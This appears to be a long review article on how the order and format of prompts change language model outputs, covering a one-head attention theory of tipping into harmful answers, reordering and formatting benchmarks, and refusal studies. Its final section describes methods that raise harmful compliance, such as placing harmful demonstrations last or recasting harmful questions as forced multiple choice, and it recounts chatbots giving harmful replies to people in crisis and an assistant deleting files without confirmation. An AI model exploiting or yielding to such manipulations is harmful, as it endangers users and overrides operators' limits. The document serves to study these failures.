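In a trained transformer, each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens, so moving a block changes the vectors of everything that follows. Averaging these vectors ignores position, but the average can still change with block order because the vectors differ. The formula can therefore give a separate forecast for each order if a tester measures the vectors again each time. The tester can then detect a harmful order, but the formula does not explain what makes it harmful.

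An experiment on Pythia-12B shows how much the vectors change as they pass through a model. Johnson and Huo tracked c·(D − B) through its 36 layers for the question about the flat Earth. In the first few layers the value was slightly negative, which favours the good answer, but it then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size. For the question about the capital of France, it grew only 25 times and ended up far smaller. The lean towards the bad answer therefore developed inside the network and was not present in the input vectors. This is a good reason to doubt conclusions that rest on fixed vectors, including the one about politeness.

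Prompt order also affects output through the model's own replies, which stay in the prompt as history. Suppose the history in the worked example already contains one bad reply, D. This reply adds exp(0.72) × (−0.34), or about −0.70, to the numerator and lowers the result by 4.6. In the version where the head gave four good outputs, it now gives at most one.

Europa Press describes an experiment in which this probably played a large part. The researchers asked the same models the same questions, about vaccines, harming people and self-harm, in two different orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. Johnson told the agency that the order of a conversation matters as much as its content.

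A complete reversal like this shows that order can decide the outcome, but not how often it does. Three questions have six possible orders and ten have more than three million, so two contrasting orders may be the extremes. Europa Press does not name the models or give the number of runs.

The experiment also mixes two variables, because by the second question the two conversations differ in their replies as well as in the order of the questions. If the first question happens to get a bad answer, every later question follows a bad example. To isolate order, a tester would have to insert the same prewritten replies in both versions.

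The formula explains the run of bad answers more easily than the run of good ones. When a delayed turn to bad output is possible, each good answer brings it one step closer. A long run of good answers therefore requires either a large n* or vectors for which good output reinforces itself.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Johnson and Huo looked for the same feedback in a Stanford collection of real chat logs. They analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm, using the Stanford team's labels for harmful content. The odds of a harmful reply were higher when more of the earlier conversation was harmful (odds ratio 4.7). They were 2.7 times as high when the user's message just before the reply was harmful. Conversation length made no measurable difference (odds ratio 1.04).

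The null result for length counts against the idea that these chatbots simply got worse as their conversations grew. The other results are compatible with many explanations. For example, a person in crisis may bring up the same dangerous subject in every message, which would produce clusters of harmful replies without any tipping point. Johnson and Huo reply that a persistent topic should give two equal odds ratios, but they offer no strong reason for that, and the size of an odds ratio depends on the unit of measurement. They also acknowledge that the analysis used labels on the text rather than measurements of the models' internal vectors.

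They say the result confirms predictions they published eleven months before the logs became available. The main text of the 2025 preprint contains a formula in which earlier content affects the turn to bad output. But the formula covers a single response, and the main text does not state the patterns they later tested on conversations.

### More layers and larger models

The most obvious objection to the formula is that no language model consists of one attention head. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) concede that the one-head model contains "massive over-simplifications" and extend it to any number of layers, each with one head and a residual connection.

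In their version, the prompt is a single vector A followed by copies of B. After all the layers, the vector that determines the next output is a blend of the two. If m is the prompt's share of the blend, the turn comes when m falls to:

m = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

For the vectors in the worked example, m is 0.08/0.19, or about 42%. The output is good as long as more than 42% of the blend comes from the prompt. The number of layers affects how fast the prompt's share falls as the answer grows. In Huo and Johnson's example, adding layers delayed the turn to bad output, up to a limit.

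This connects the formula with the theories of position bias, which also calculate how much each earlier token contributes to the last vector. The two could in principle be combined, with position determining how much weight a rule gets and the dot products determining whether that weight is enough. Huo and Johnson have not done this, and for simplicity they leave out position encodings, which are one of the main sources of recency bias.

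Other follow-ups tested how well the mechanism holds in a fuller network. Johnson and Huo ran a complete transformer layer, with ten heads and all the usual components, from 50 random starting points. The output turned bad within 12 steps in every run, and at step 5 in 40 of them, while the simple formula gives step 4. The agreement is close, but the attention weights varied only slightly, at random, from those the formula assumes, and training can change weights much more.

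Huo and Johnson removed every component of GPT-2 except attention and found that the output still fell into repetition. Removing the other components changed the words and could shift when the repetition began. This supports the claim that attention alone can cause tipping, at least for repetitive text, but it is weaker support for a theory of harmful advice.

The largest model in the series is Llama-3.1-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Johnson and Huo had it continue a prompt about the flat Earth at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.1 and sorted the results by how repetitive or erratic the sentences were. As the temperature rose, the text became erratic, settled back into a fixed pattern between 0.3 and 0.4, and then became erratic again. A local user therefore cannot assume that a slightly lower temperature always makes output more stable. The experiment measured patterns in the text but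 did not test whether n* was right for this model.

### From GPT-2 to current chat models

All seven models in the main test are base models, trained only to continue text. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and none of the others is newer than 2023. The models have no chat template, no system role and no training to refuse, so GPT-2 has no safeguard that could fail when it continues a question about the Earth with a false statement.

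Johnson and Huo see this as a strength. Since GPT-2 turns bad under greedy decoding and without any safety training, neither random sampling nor a flaw in that training can be the basic cause. They also cite audits by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, showing that commercial chatbots with every kind of safeguard still give harmful answers. They conclude that safety training changes the vectors for good and bad output but leaves the competition between them in place.

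The argument correctly shows that a model can turn bad even when it has no safety training that could fail, but it does not follow that current chat models fail for the same reason. The formula also allows for a model in which B matches itself better than it matches D, so that a good answer never turns bad later. Safety training might well have this effect for many requests. The audits cannot settle whether it does, because they record only what the chatbots wrote, and outsiders cannot read the internal vectors of a closed model.

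Johnson and Huo also compared the direction from B to D in Pythia-12B with a refusal direction, a pattern in the internal vectors that other researchers have linked to refusing requests. The cosine between the two directions was 0.04 (almost no overlap) for the control question and 0.38 to 0.65 for the contested subjects. They take this as evidence that their measure captures more than the refusal direction. But Pythia never learned to refuse requests, so a chat model may give different results.

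Researchers could test the formula directly on open-weight models. They could measure the vectors in a base model and in its safety-trained version, predict n* for several orderings of the same prompt, and compare the predictions with both versions' output. Apart from a few remarks on Llama, the published tests do not cover the models that people now run locally.

Outside reaction has so far provided little evidence for or against the theory. Huo and Johnson report that legal commentators and other physicists have taken up the one-head model. This shows interest in the idea, but it is not a replication of the results. Europa Press quotes only the two researchers.

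Johnson and Huo hope that future phones will include a warning light based on the formula. The calculation needs only a few dot products for each new token, and someone who runs an open-weight model can read the vectors it requires. Choosing phrases that represent good and bad output in each field is harder. For a medical assistant, Johnson and Huo suggest clinical guidelines and documented misdiagnoses. The accounting firm would need examples of proper requests for confirmation and of unauthorised deletions, and it would get many false alarms if the light responded to "do not delete" as it does to "delete".

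## Experiments on ordinary tasks: reordering and reformatting the prompt

Theory explains why prompt order can matter, but it does not reliably predict how many answers will change. To measure this on ordinary tasks, researchers take questions with known answers and vary the order or layout of the prompt while keeping the model and content fixed. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, so they show how easily a model's output changes, but not whether it becomes more harmful.

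### The order of demonstrations

In the best-known early experiment on demonstrations, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) showed models four short film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and asked them to label a new one. They tried all 24 orders of the four demonstrations on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy often varied less in larger models, but on some tasks the problem remained even for models with billions of parameters.

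A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. The largest GPT-2 scored 88.7% with one order, while the next size down scored 51.6% with the same order. Lu and colleagues also compared how the 24 orders ranked on two versions of GPT-3, with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the rankings agree and values close to 0 mean they are unrelated.

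In most of the bad orders, the models gave far too many reviews the same label. The researchers used this to find better orders without any labelled test data. They had the model write new reviews and label them under each order, then chose the order whose labels had the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of reviews that receive a given label. Entropy is highest when the labels are evenly balanced. For the largest GPT-2, choosing orders this way raised the average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method would be a poor way to order a safety prompt, because the right answer may be the same every time, as it is for the accounting firm's assistant, which should always ask before it deletes a file.

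GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 had no chat training, and current models are much less sensitive to the order of demonstrations. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano. For each task, the researchers drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten random orders and ran 500 test questions. On average, accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 when the demonstrations themselves changed. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would be about 6 points apart.

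That is a modest effect, but too large to be random variation on individual questions. Even if 80% of the 500 questions were decided by coin toss, the standard deviation would be only 2 points. Model size was at best a rough guide to the size of the effect. The figure was 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.6 for Gemma-3-27B, 2.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 2.3 for GPT-5-nano.

An operator with labelled examples can search for a good order. On classification tasks, the best of 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order the researchers found, and about 250 labelled questions were enough to pick it out. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another set, so the operator has to repeat the search for each task, and probably for each model.

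### Shuffled sentences, options and passages

The order of the question and its material can also vary. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) compared the original order of the inputs with a random order on five tasks. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which run only on OpenAI's servers, so the results are only indirect evidence about local models. The table gives scores for prompts without demonstrations, before and after shuffling. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model picks wrong answers or misses right ones.

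| Task | What changed places | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | The two sentences | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Which answer would a person prefer? | The two answers | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Which passage best fits a query? | Up to ten passages | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | The four options | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
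| Medical exam (MedMCQA) | The four options | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

Adding demonstrations did not reliably help. On the preferred-answer task, GPT-4o mini fell from 0.55 to 0.48 with them.

Shuffling nearly always hurt performance, which is odd because the original order of two answers should have no advantage over the reverse. Guan and colleagues suggest that training had made the models work better with material in a certain order, or had even included the exact test items. In the passage task, shuffling also changed the layout of one prompt printed in the paper. Two of its ten passages are empty, and the shuffle moved them from the end to second and seventh place.

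These averages also hide how many individual answers changed. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) put the options of each exam question in different orders for several versions of a model called Jev. On 731 questions with ten options each, 28 to 29.5% of the answers that were right at first went wrong in a later order, but about as many wrong answers became right, so accuracy varied by only about 2 points between orders.

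Flip rates depend partly on how many orders are tested. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that handle both text and images, counts an item as flipped if any of six orders changes the answer. Testing more orders can raise this rate but never lower it, so it is not comparable with a flip rate between two prompts.

Long lists pose the same problem for recent open models. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) put up to 2,000 items into one prompt, in seven order patterns, and asked models including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the most common label. As an attempted remedy, each model wrote its own instruction for the task, but this lowered overall accuracy for all three models in that comparison.

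### Moving a whole block

Moving the document or the instruction can hurt performance far more than shuffling the options. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compared prompts that give a passage, then a question, then the options, with prompts that put the passage last. The second order sharply reduced accuracy on every benchmark. A straightforward explanation is that the causal mask makes the model process the question and options without access to the passage.

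The paper tested other explanations. Chat and base models had nearly the same losses in nine matched pairs, whereas chat models should have lost more if chat training had made the usual order familiar. Five demonstrations in the unusual order recovered only 3.1%. The models could still recall the options, so they had not forgotten them by the end of the passage.

The position of the instruction can also affect accuracy, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) moved the instruction and the list of labels ahead of the text the model had to classify. Accuracy fell for all five chat models on both single-sentence tasks, by up to 47 points when they sorted news items by topic. The same move changed accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks by at most about 6 points in either direction.

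Together, these results favour putting the material before the question or instruction. For the accounting firm, that means placing the storage notice before the employee's request. Neither paper tested a standing rule that competes with a later request, so the results don't show where the rule about confirmation should go.

### Every order of a few phrases

The experiment closest to an ordinary local set-up comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Prompt Phrase Ordering Using Large Language Models in HPC*, Thomason and Klasky (2024) ran a small Llama 3 chat model through Ollama, a free tool that many local users have, but they used the Frontier supercomputer to run every permutation.

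The first test used school mathematics problems and four phrases, among them "Let's think step by step" and a longer one that tells the model to make a plan. A prompt could contain any number of the four, in any order, with the problem anywhere among them. With i phrases there are C(4, i) ways to choose them and (i + 1)! ways to arrange them together with the problem, which gives:

1 + 8 + 36 + 96 + 120 = 261 prompts

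Thomason and Klasky ran each prompt on all 1,319 problems, which produced about 344,000 answers in total, and compared the 20 best prompts with the 20 worst. In the best prompts, "Let's think step by step" tended to come nearer the start and the planning phrase nearer the end. As the number of phrases grew, average accuracy fell and accuracy varied more between prompts. They therefore advise keeping prompts short.

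Thomason and Klasky's scoring weakens the comparison because they counted an answer as right if the correct number appeared anywhere in it. If the solution is 24, a reply that mentions 24 in its working but gives 8 as the final answer still passes. They acknowledge this and think it was rare, but the scoring may still favour prompts that make the model write out more steps, because longer working contains more numbers.

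In the second test, the model summarised medical databases by following six numbered instructions, such as to give the year the database began and to list publications that cite it. Thomason and Klasky ran all 720 possible orders of the instructions and had a language model score the summaries for relevance, fluency, consistency and coherence. Pairs of orders that differed at two or three positions had scores almost as far apart as pairs that differed at four to six. They conclude that a small change to the order is nearly as likely to shift the score substantially as a complete reshuffle.

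This conclusion depends on how the researchers counted changes in order. Moving the first instruction to the end counts as a complete reshuffle because all six positions then hold a different instruction, even though the other five instructions keep their sequence. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the researchers used one set of model settings and did not report how much the scores varied when the order stayed the same. The experiment used one model, one set of phrases and five database names, so it suggests that order can matter on a typical local installation, but its advice on where to put each phrase may not apply elsewhere.

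A different paper titled *Order Matters*, on instructions with several constraints, reports that models of several architectures and sizes did better when the hardest constraints came first.

### Instructions that jump about

Some prompts tell the model to work through their parts out of order. For example, a form may say "if no, go to question 12", and an office procedure may send the reader back to an earlier step. Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026), in *RIFT*, tested prompts of this kind at Emory University with questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

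Each prompt held between 10 and 300 numbered questions. Each question was followed by an arrow and a command giving the number of the question to answer next. In linear prompts, this was always the next question in the list. In jumping prompts, it was a fixed number of places ahead, wrapping round at the end of the list. The researchers chose a jump length that shares no factor with the number of questions, so the path visits each question exactly once. With five questions and jumps of two, for example, the path is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The model had to return only the answers, separated by commas, in the order of the path.

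They ran six open models in what they describe as 10,000 evaluations and also asked each question on its own as a baseline. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | One question at a time | List in order | List with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct answers | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
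| Qwen3-30B, direct answers | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |

The paper reports a drop of up to 72%, meaning percentage points relative to single questions. Qwen3-30B without reasoning fell by 73 points, losing 35 on lists in the normal order (linear prompts) and another 38 when jumps were added. Most of gpt-oss-20b's drop came from the long list, and the jumps lowered its score by only 13 more points. It scored zero on at least half of the linear prompts, which suggests that it failed to carry out the list at all rather than getting a series of answers wrong.

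Unlike the other reorderings, jumping prompts also change the task. The questions stay in place, but the correct output is a different list, which a person would also find harder to produce. RIFT therefore shows that models often fail to follow a sequence that departs from the order of the text, even when they can answer the questions. It doesn't show that they give different answers to equivalent prompts. Reasoning helped more than size did, since the 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned first beat the 30-billion-parameter model that did not.

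*Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026), a thesis that extends the project, distinguishes steps that models skip from steps they attempt but get wrong. Models attempted only about 21% of the steps in ordinary jumping prompts. More structured prompts, such as those that had the model plan first or write out the path, raised this to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%. With these prompts, models still gave wrong answers or put answers in the wrong places. Paths that a model wrote for itself worked about 17% better than ready-made paths in the same format.

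This second kind of failure is more worrying in an agent. Suppose the accounting firm's procedure sends the assistant from step 2 to a confirmation in step 6, then back to a deletion in step 3. An assistant that slips into following the steps in the order they are written will delete the file before asking for confirmation. Numbering and listing the steps in the order they should be carried out avoids this problem.

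### Equivalent formats

The standard way to measure format effects is FormatSpread, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. It starts with a grammar of rules for building formats. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text. The rules can change the separator, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the way options are numbered, such as (A) or [I]. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and their descriptors differ at most in capitalization. The researchers excluded combinations that no one would naturally write.

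Instead of one score, the method reports the interval from the lowest accuracy to the highest, whose width is the spread. Trying 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread saves most of them with Thompson sampling, a technique for dividing a limited number of trials among many options:

- For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its accuracy, based on its right and wrong answers so far.
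- In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution and tests the format with the highest value on a small batch of new questions, for example 20.
- It updates that format's distribution with the results and starts the next round.
- Halfway through the budget, it switches to the format with the lowest value, to find the worst one.

Most trials therefore go to formats that may be the best or the worst. With 51,200 answers, the estimated spread was within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats gave an error of about 4 points.

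Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The paper's most famous figure, 76 points, is the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. In one task, sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the version with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

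Format also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time. A tester also could not easily improve a format step by step. When two small changes were made in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, the same rate as if the three scores were in random order.

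The spread depends on the two most extreme formats, so it tends to grow with the number tested. LLaMA-2-70B's median spread of 17.1 points over 320 formats therefore doesn't show that it is less stable than the models with a median spread of 7.5 points over ten formats.

### One character between the examples

Two years later, in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating several worked examples in the prompt. They tried 30 separators, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign. They used chat models and put all the examples and the question in the user's message.

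| Model | Lowest MMLU score | Highest MMLU score | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 (ampersand) | 52.0 (new line) | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 (hash sign) | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 (question mark) | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 16.1 | 2.6 |

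MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a science exam, are both multiple-choice tests, but the spread is much wider on MMLU. A warning based on MMLU alone would exaggerate the problem for someone whose task resembles ARC-Challenge.

GPT-4o had an even larger spread on MMLU, from 33.0 with a question mark as the separator to 78.6 with an at sign. But its mean was 69.3 and its standard deviation 8.8, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most separators gave fairly similar scores.

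Su and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention. In a task where the model looks up a key in a list, Llama-3.1-8B's attention to the correct key was about 25% higher when new lines, rather than spaces, separated the entries. The model's accuracy on this task ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Adding a line that names the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's on a common-sense test from 29.9% to 57.8%. Training Llama-3.2-3B further with randomly varied separators did not help.

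Newer and larger models are not reliably less sensitive to format changes. Llama-3.1-70B had slightly smaller spreads than the 8-billion version on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but a larger one on the common-sense test (40 points versus 29). In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured an average spread of only 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B across five ways of requesting an answer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML in which the more capable GPT-4 was less sensitive than GPT-3.5 but still affected. The open models in these format experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in the models people download now is uncertain.

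### Rigid marking or a real change?

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues this by comparing two ways of marking the same answers. Four open and three closed models answered questions from six benchmarks by greedy decoding. The questions were put into 12 templates that differed in wording, in labels such as "A:" or "(1)", and in how they asked for the answer.

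The first way was conventional. For multiple-choice questions, a program takes the listed option that the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. For some open questions, it extracts an answer by fixed rules and compares it with the expected one. The second way used a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, conventional marking gave Gemma-2-9B scores from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the judge's range as 17 points, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't be that far apart; 1.7 would fit.) The average rank correlation between templates, which measures how similarly they rank the four open models, rose from about 0.31 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt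 sensitivity may come more from the evaluation than from the models.

The evidence is strong for ARC-Challenge and weaker elsewhere. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark, it was already 0.96 with fixed rules, because those rules recognise equivalent formulas. Careful rules can therefore do as well as a judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) also points out that judge models are sensitive to the wording of their prompts.

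Many answers can also change while the ranking stays stable. Human annotators marked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions. It changed under at least one template for the other 27%, and for almost half of the questions on GPQA. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as a sign of stability, but few testers would do so if the items were requests to delete files.

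The objection most weakens results that rely on conventional marking. Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options or checked whether the answer began with the expected words, so their 76-point gap is weak evidence of the difference a person reading the answers would have seen. Lu and colleagues also took the most probable label. In both studies, the format or order changed the model's probabilities, but perhaps not the answer it would have written at greater length. In the separator study, GPT-4o averaged 69% on MMLU, but it scored 83 to 84 out of 100 in the experiments of Guan and colleagues, so the separator study's set-up may also have missed correct answers.

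Strict scoring is less likely to distort order experiments, because they usually ask for the answer in the same form each time. Guan and colleagues asked for only "Option 1" or "Option 2" in both the original and the shuffled order. A strict program should miss about as many correct answers in either order, unless the order affects how well the model keeps to that form. Hua and colleagues did not test reordering, since their templates varied the wording and answer format but kept the blocks in the same order.

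The errors in RIFT also remain errors when the answers are read generously. Jaffe and colleagues already used a judge model, whose verdicts agreed with a manual check on 98 of 100 items. The judge also flagged answers that were correct for a different question in the same prompt, and these are in the wrong place on any reading. By Reicin's count, violations of the required order made up 33 to 60% of the failures.

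### When a program reads the answer

On a local system, another program often reads the model's output, so a formatting error is a real error. Mehta's experiment shows how common such errors can be. It covered seven question-answering tasks and four open models, with 140,000 answers. Mehta used five templates to request the same answer in different forms, for example as plain text, as a JSON object (a standard data format) or between fixed markers, and recorded both accuracy and the share of answers that the marking program could read.

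| Model | Average spread in accuracy (points) | Average spread in readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. In 85% of its replies, it put a line of Markdown code formatting before the JSON object, although the prompt forbade Markdown. The program could read only 2.8% of its JSON replies and marked 0.7% as correct. The limit of 24 tokens per answer probably added to the failures, especially with the template that asked for reasoning before the answer.

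Prompts can also score differently because some replies can't be read by the scoring method, even when the model's knowledge is the same. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared a strict prompt, which required replies to begin with "Answer:", with a permissive one. Adding a backup rule for reading answers from free text raised the permissive prompt's score by 8.5 points and didn't change the strict prompt's score. The paper therefore gives no estimate of how the instruction itself affected accuracy.

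A judge model would correct the score in such an experiment, but the accounting firm's command would still fail if its software expects a bare JSON object and the assistant adds a line of formatting, even if a person would understand the reply. Mehta recommends constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that would break the required format. The software can then read the reply, though the reply may still name the wrong file.

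A loose parser can be more dangerous than a strict one. A strict parser that finds no valid command can stop and report an error. A loose parser that searches the reply for the word "delete" and a file name could treat "I will not delete invoices_2017 until you confirm it" as a command to delete the file.

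## Experiments on refusals and harmful answers

To study refusals, researchers send a model requests it should decline. They keep each request fixed, vary the text around it, and sort the replies into refusals and answers, usually with a judge model.

### The order of harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave four open models invented conversations of 64 exchanges followed by a new harmful request. The user asked for something harmless in 32 of the exchanges and something harmful in the other 32, and the assistant always helped. Dai and Patel took the 1,404 final requests from public test collections and ran each one twice, with different exchanges before it each time. The compliance rate is the share of replies that the judge model, WildGuard, did not class as refusals.

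They compared five arrangements of the examples:

| Position of the 32 harmful examples | The 16 exchanges just before the request | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last | All harmful | Highest |
| Alternating with the harmless ones | Half harmful | In between |
| Random | About half harmful | In between |
| In the middle | All harmless | Lowest |
| First | All harmless | Lowest |

Gemma-4-31B complied about 35 percentage points more often when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. The spread across arrangements was about 19 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 13 for OLMo-3.1-32B. For GPT-OSS-20B, all arrangements were within 1 or 2 points of each other. With about 2,800 replies per arrangement, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 3 or 4 points.

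For Llama, the order even determined whether the examples made it refuse less or more often. It complied with 34% of the harmful requests when the prompt had no examples. With the 64 examples, it complied with about 41% when the harmful examples came last and about 22% when they came first.

This is a recency effect. Harmful examples had no more effect at the start than in the middle, so there was no sign of primacy.

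Dai and Patel repeated the test with other mixes of harmful and harmless examples. With 16 harmful examples out of 64, Gemma complied with 51% of requests when the harmful ones came last and 22 to 32% in the other arrangements. With 48 harmful examples, alternating them with harmless ones produced slightly more compliance (72.5%) than putting them all last (68.3%). This is probably still consistent with the recency effect, because the 16 harmless examples run out halfway through the alternating conversation, so its last 32 exchanges are all harmful too.

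In a separate test, Dai and Patel added harmless examples before a fixed number of harmful ones. According to their fitted model, 32 harmless examples roughly halved the odds of compliance for Gemma and Llama, made no clear difference for OLMo, and raised the odds by about 12% for GPT-OSS-20B.

In an earlier version of OLMo, trained only on sample answers, however, 32 harmless examples in the conversation history raised the odds of compliance by almost 40%. The effect disappeared after the developers also trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

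Even one harmless exchange before a request can make a model less likely to comply. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine hosted models on 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution. As a control, Jordan first asked a neutral factual question on the same topic and left the answer in the conversation. This lowered compliance with the final request on all nine models, by 4 to 35 points. The requests were mild, so the size of the effect may differ for dangerous ones.

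Dai and Patel also found that detecting refusals by their opening words can be unreliable. When every example reply began with the same phrase of agreement, about half of Llama's refusals began with it too, so a program that checked only the opening would have counted them as compliance. Gemma almost never copied the phrase when it refused.

### Why GPT-OSS-20B barely reacted

Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to withstand long runs of harmful examples, but they have no direct evidence for this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) offers limited support. It reports that the model resists known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. That test added a known jailbreak to a request, which is different from a long run of harmful examples.

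OpenAI also taught the model an instruction hierarchy, which gives system messages priority over user messages. The hierarchy is a less likely explanation because the order experiment varied earlier user and assistant messages and did not include a system rule that conflicted with a user's request. The two GPT-OSS models also generally did worse than o4-mini on OpenAI's tests of the hierarchy.

The model complied with only 10.3% of harmful requests when there were no examples, so refusals may have been too likely for the order to matter. But OLMo's starting rate was also low, at 15.7%, and it still had a spread of 13 points, so a low starting rate is probably not the whole explanation.

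Another possibility is that writing out its reasoning before it answers draws GPT-OSS-20B's attention back to the request. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment at the model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. An unfamiliar writing style is an unlikely cause, because a copy of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the replies in the examples.

### From an open question to a forced choice

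A prompt's format can also leave a model no obvious way to refuse. For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options, and put every question into seven formats. The first was the open question, and the next three added the options, labelled the prompt as multiple choice and asked for a choice. The last three also asked for reasons and then for more and more detail.

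They tested 14 models, setting the temperature to zero where they could. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave harmful help, or if it chose or defended a harmful option with more than just a letter. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the seven formats in English.

| Model | Open question | Options added | Choice requested | Choice with reasons | Most detail requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
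| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 55.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0 | 41.7 | 79.3 | 88.7 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.7 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

The open models that people can run on a laptop did much worse than GPT-5, and their scores on open-ended questions did not predict this. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both gave unsafe answers to about 5% of the open-ended questions, but when the prompt asked for a choice, the rate was 9% for Llama and 99% for Qwen.

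Part of Llama's jump from 9% to 70% may come from the scoring, because a bare letter did not count as unsafe and asking for reasons gives the judge more text that could. When only answers with concrete steps or similarly useful detail were counted, the average across all models still rose, from 5% for the open question to 52% when models were asked to choose an option and give reasons.

The options add harmful content that the open question lacks, so the experiment does not strictly isolate the effect of format. When Chen and colleagues removed the options but still asked for an answer and an explanation, GPT-4o's unsafe rate in Chinese fell from 31% to 8.7%. From the second format onwards, however, only the instructions change, while the question and options stay the same, so the increase for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 7.7% to 96.7% is a very large wording effect.

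The order of the options mattered too. When Chen and colleagues shuffled them, GPT-4o chose a different option in a third of the cases where it complied both before and after the shuffle.

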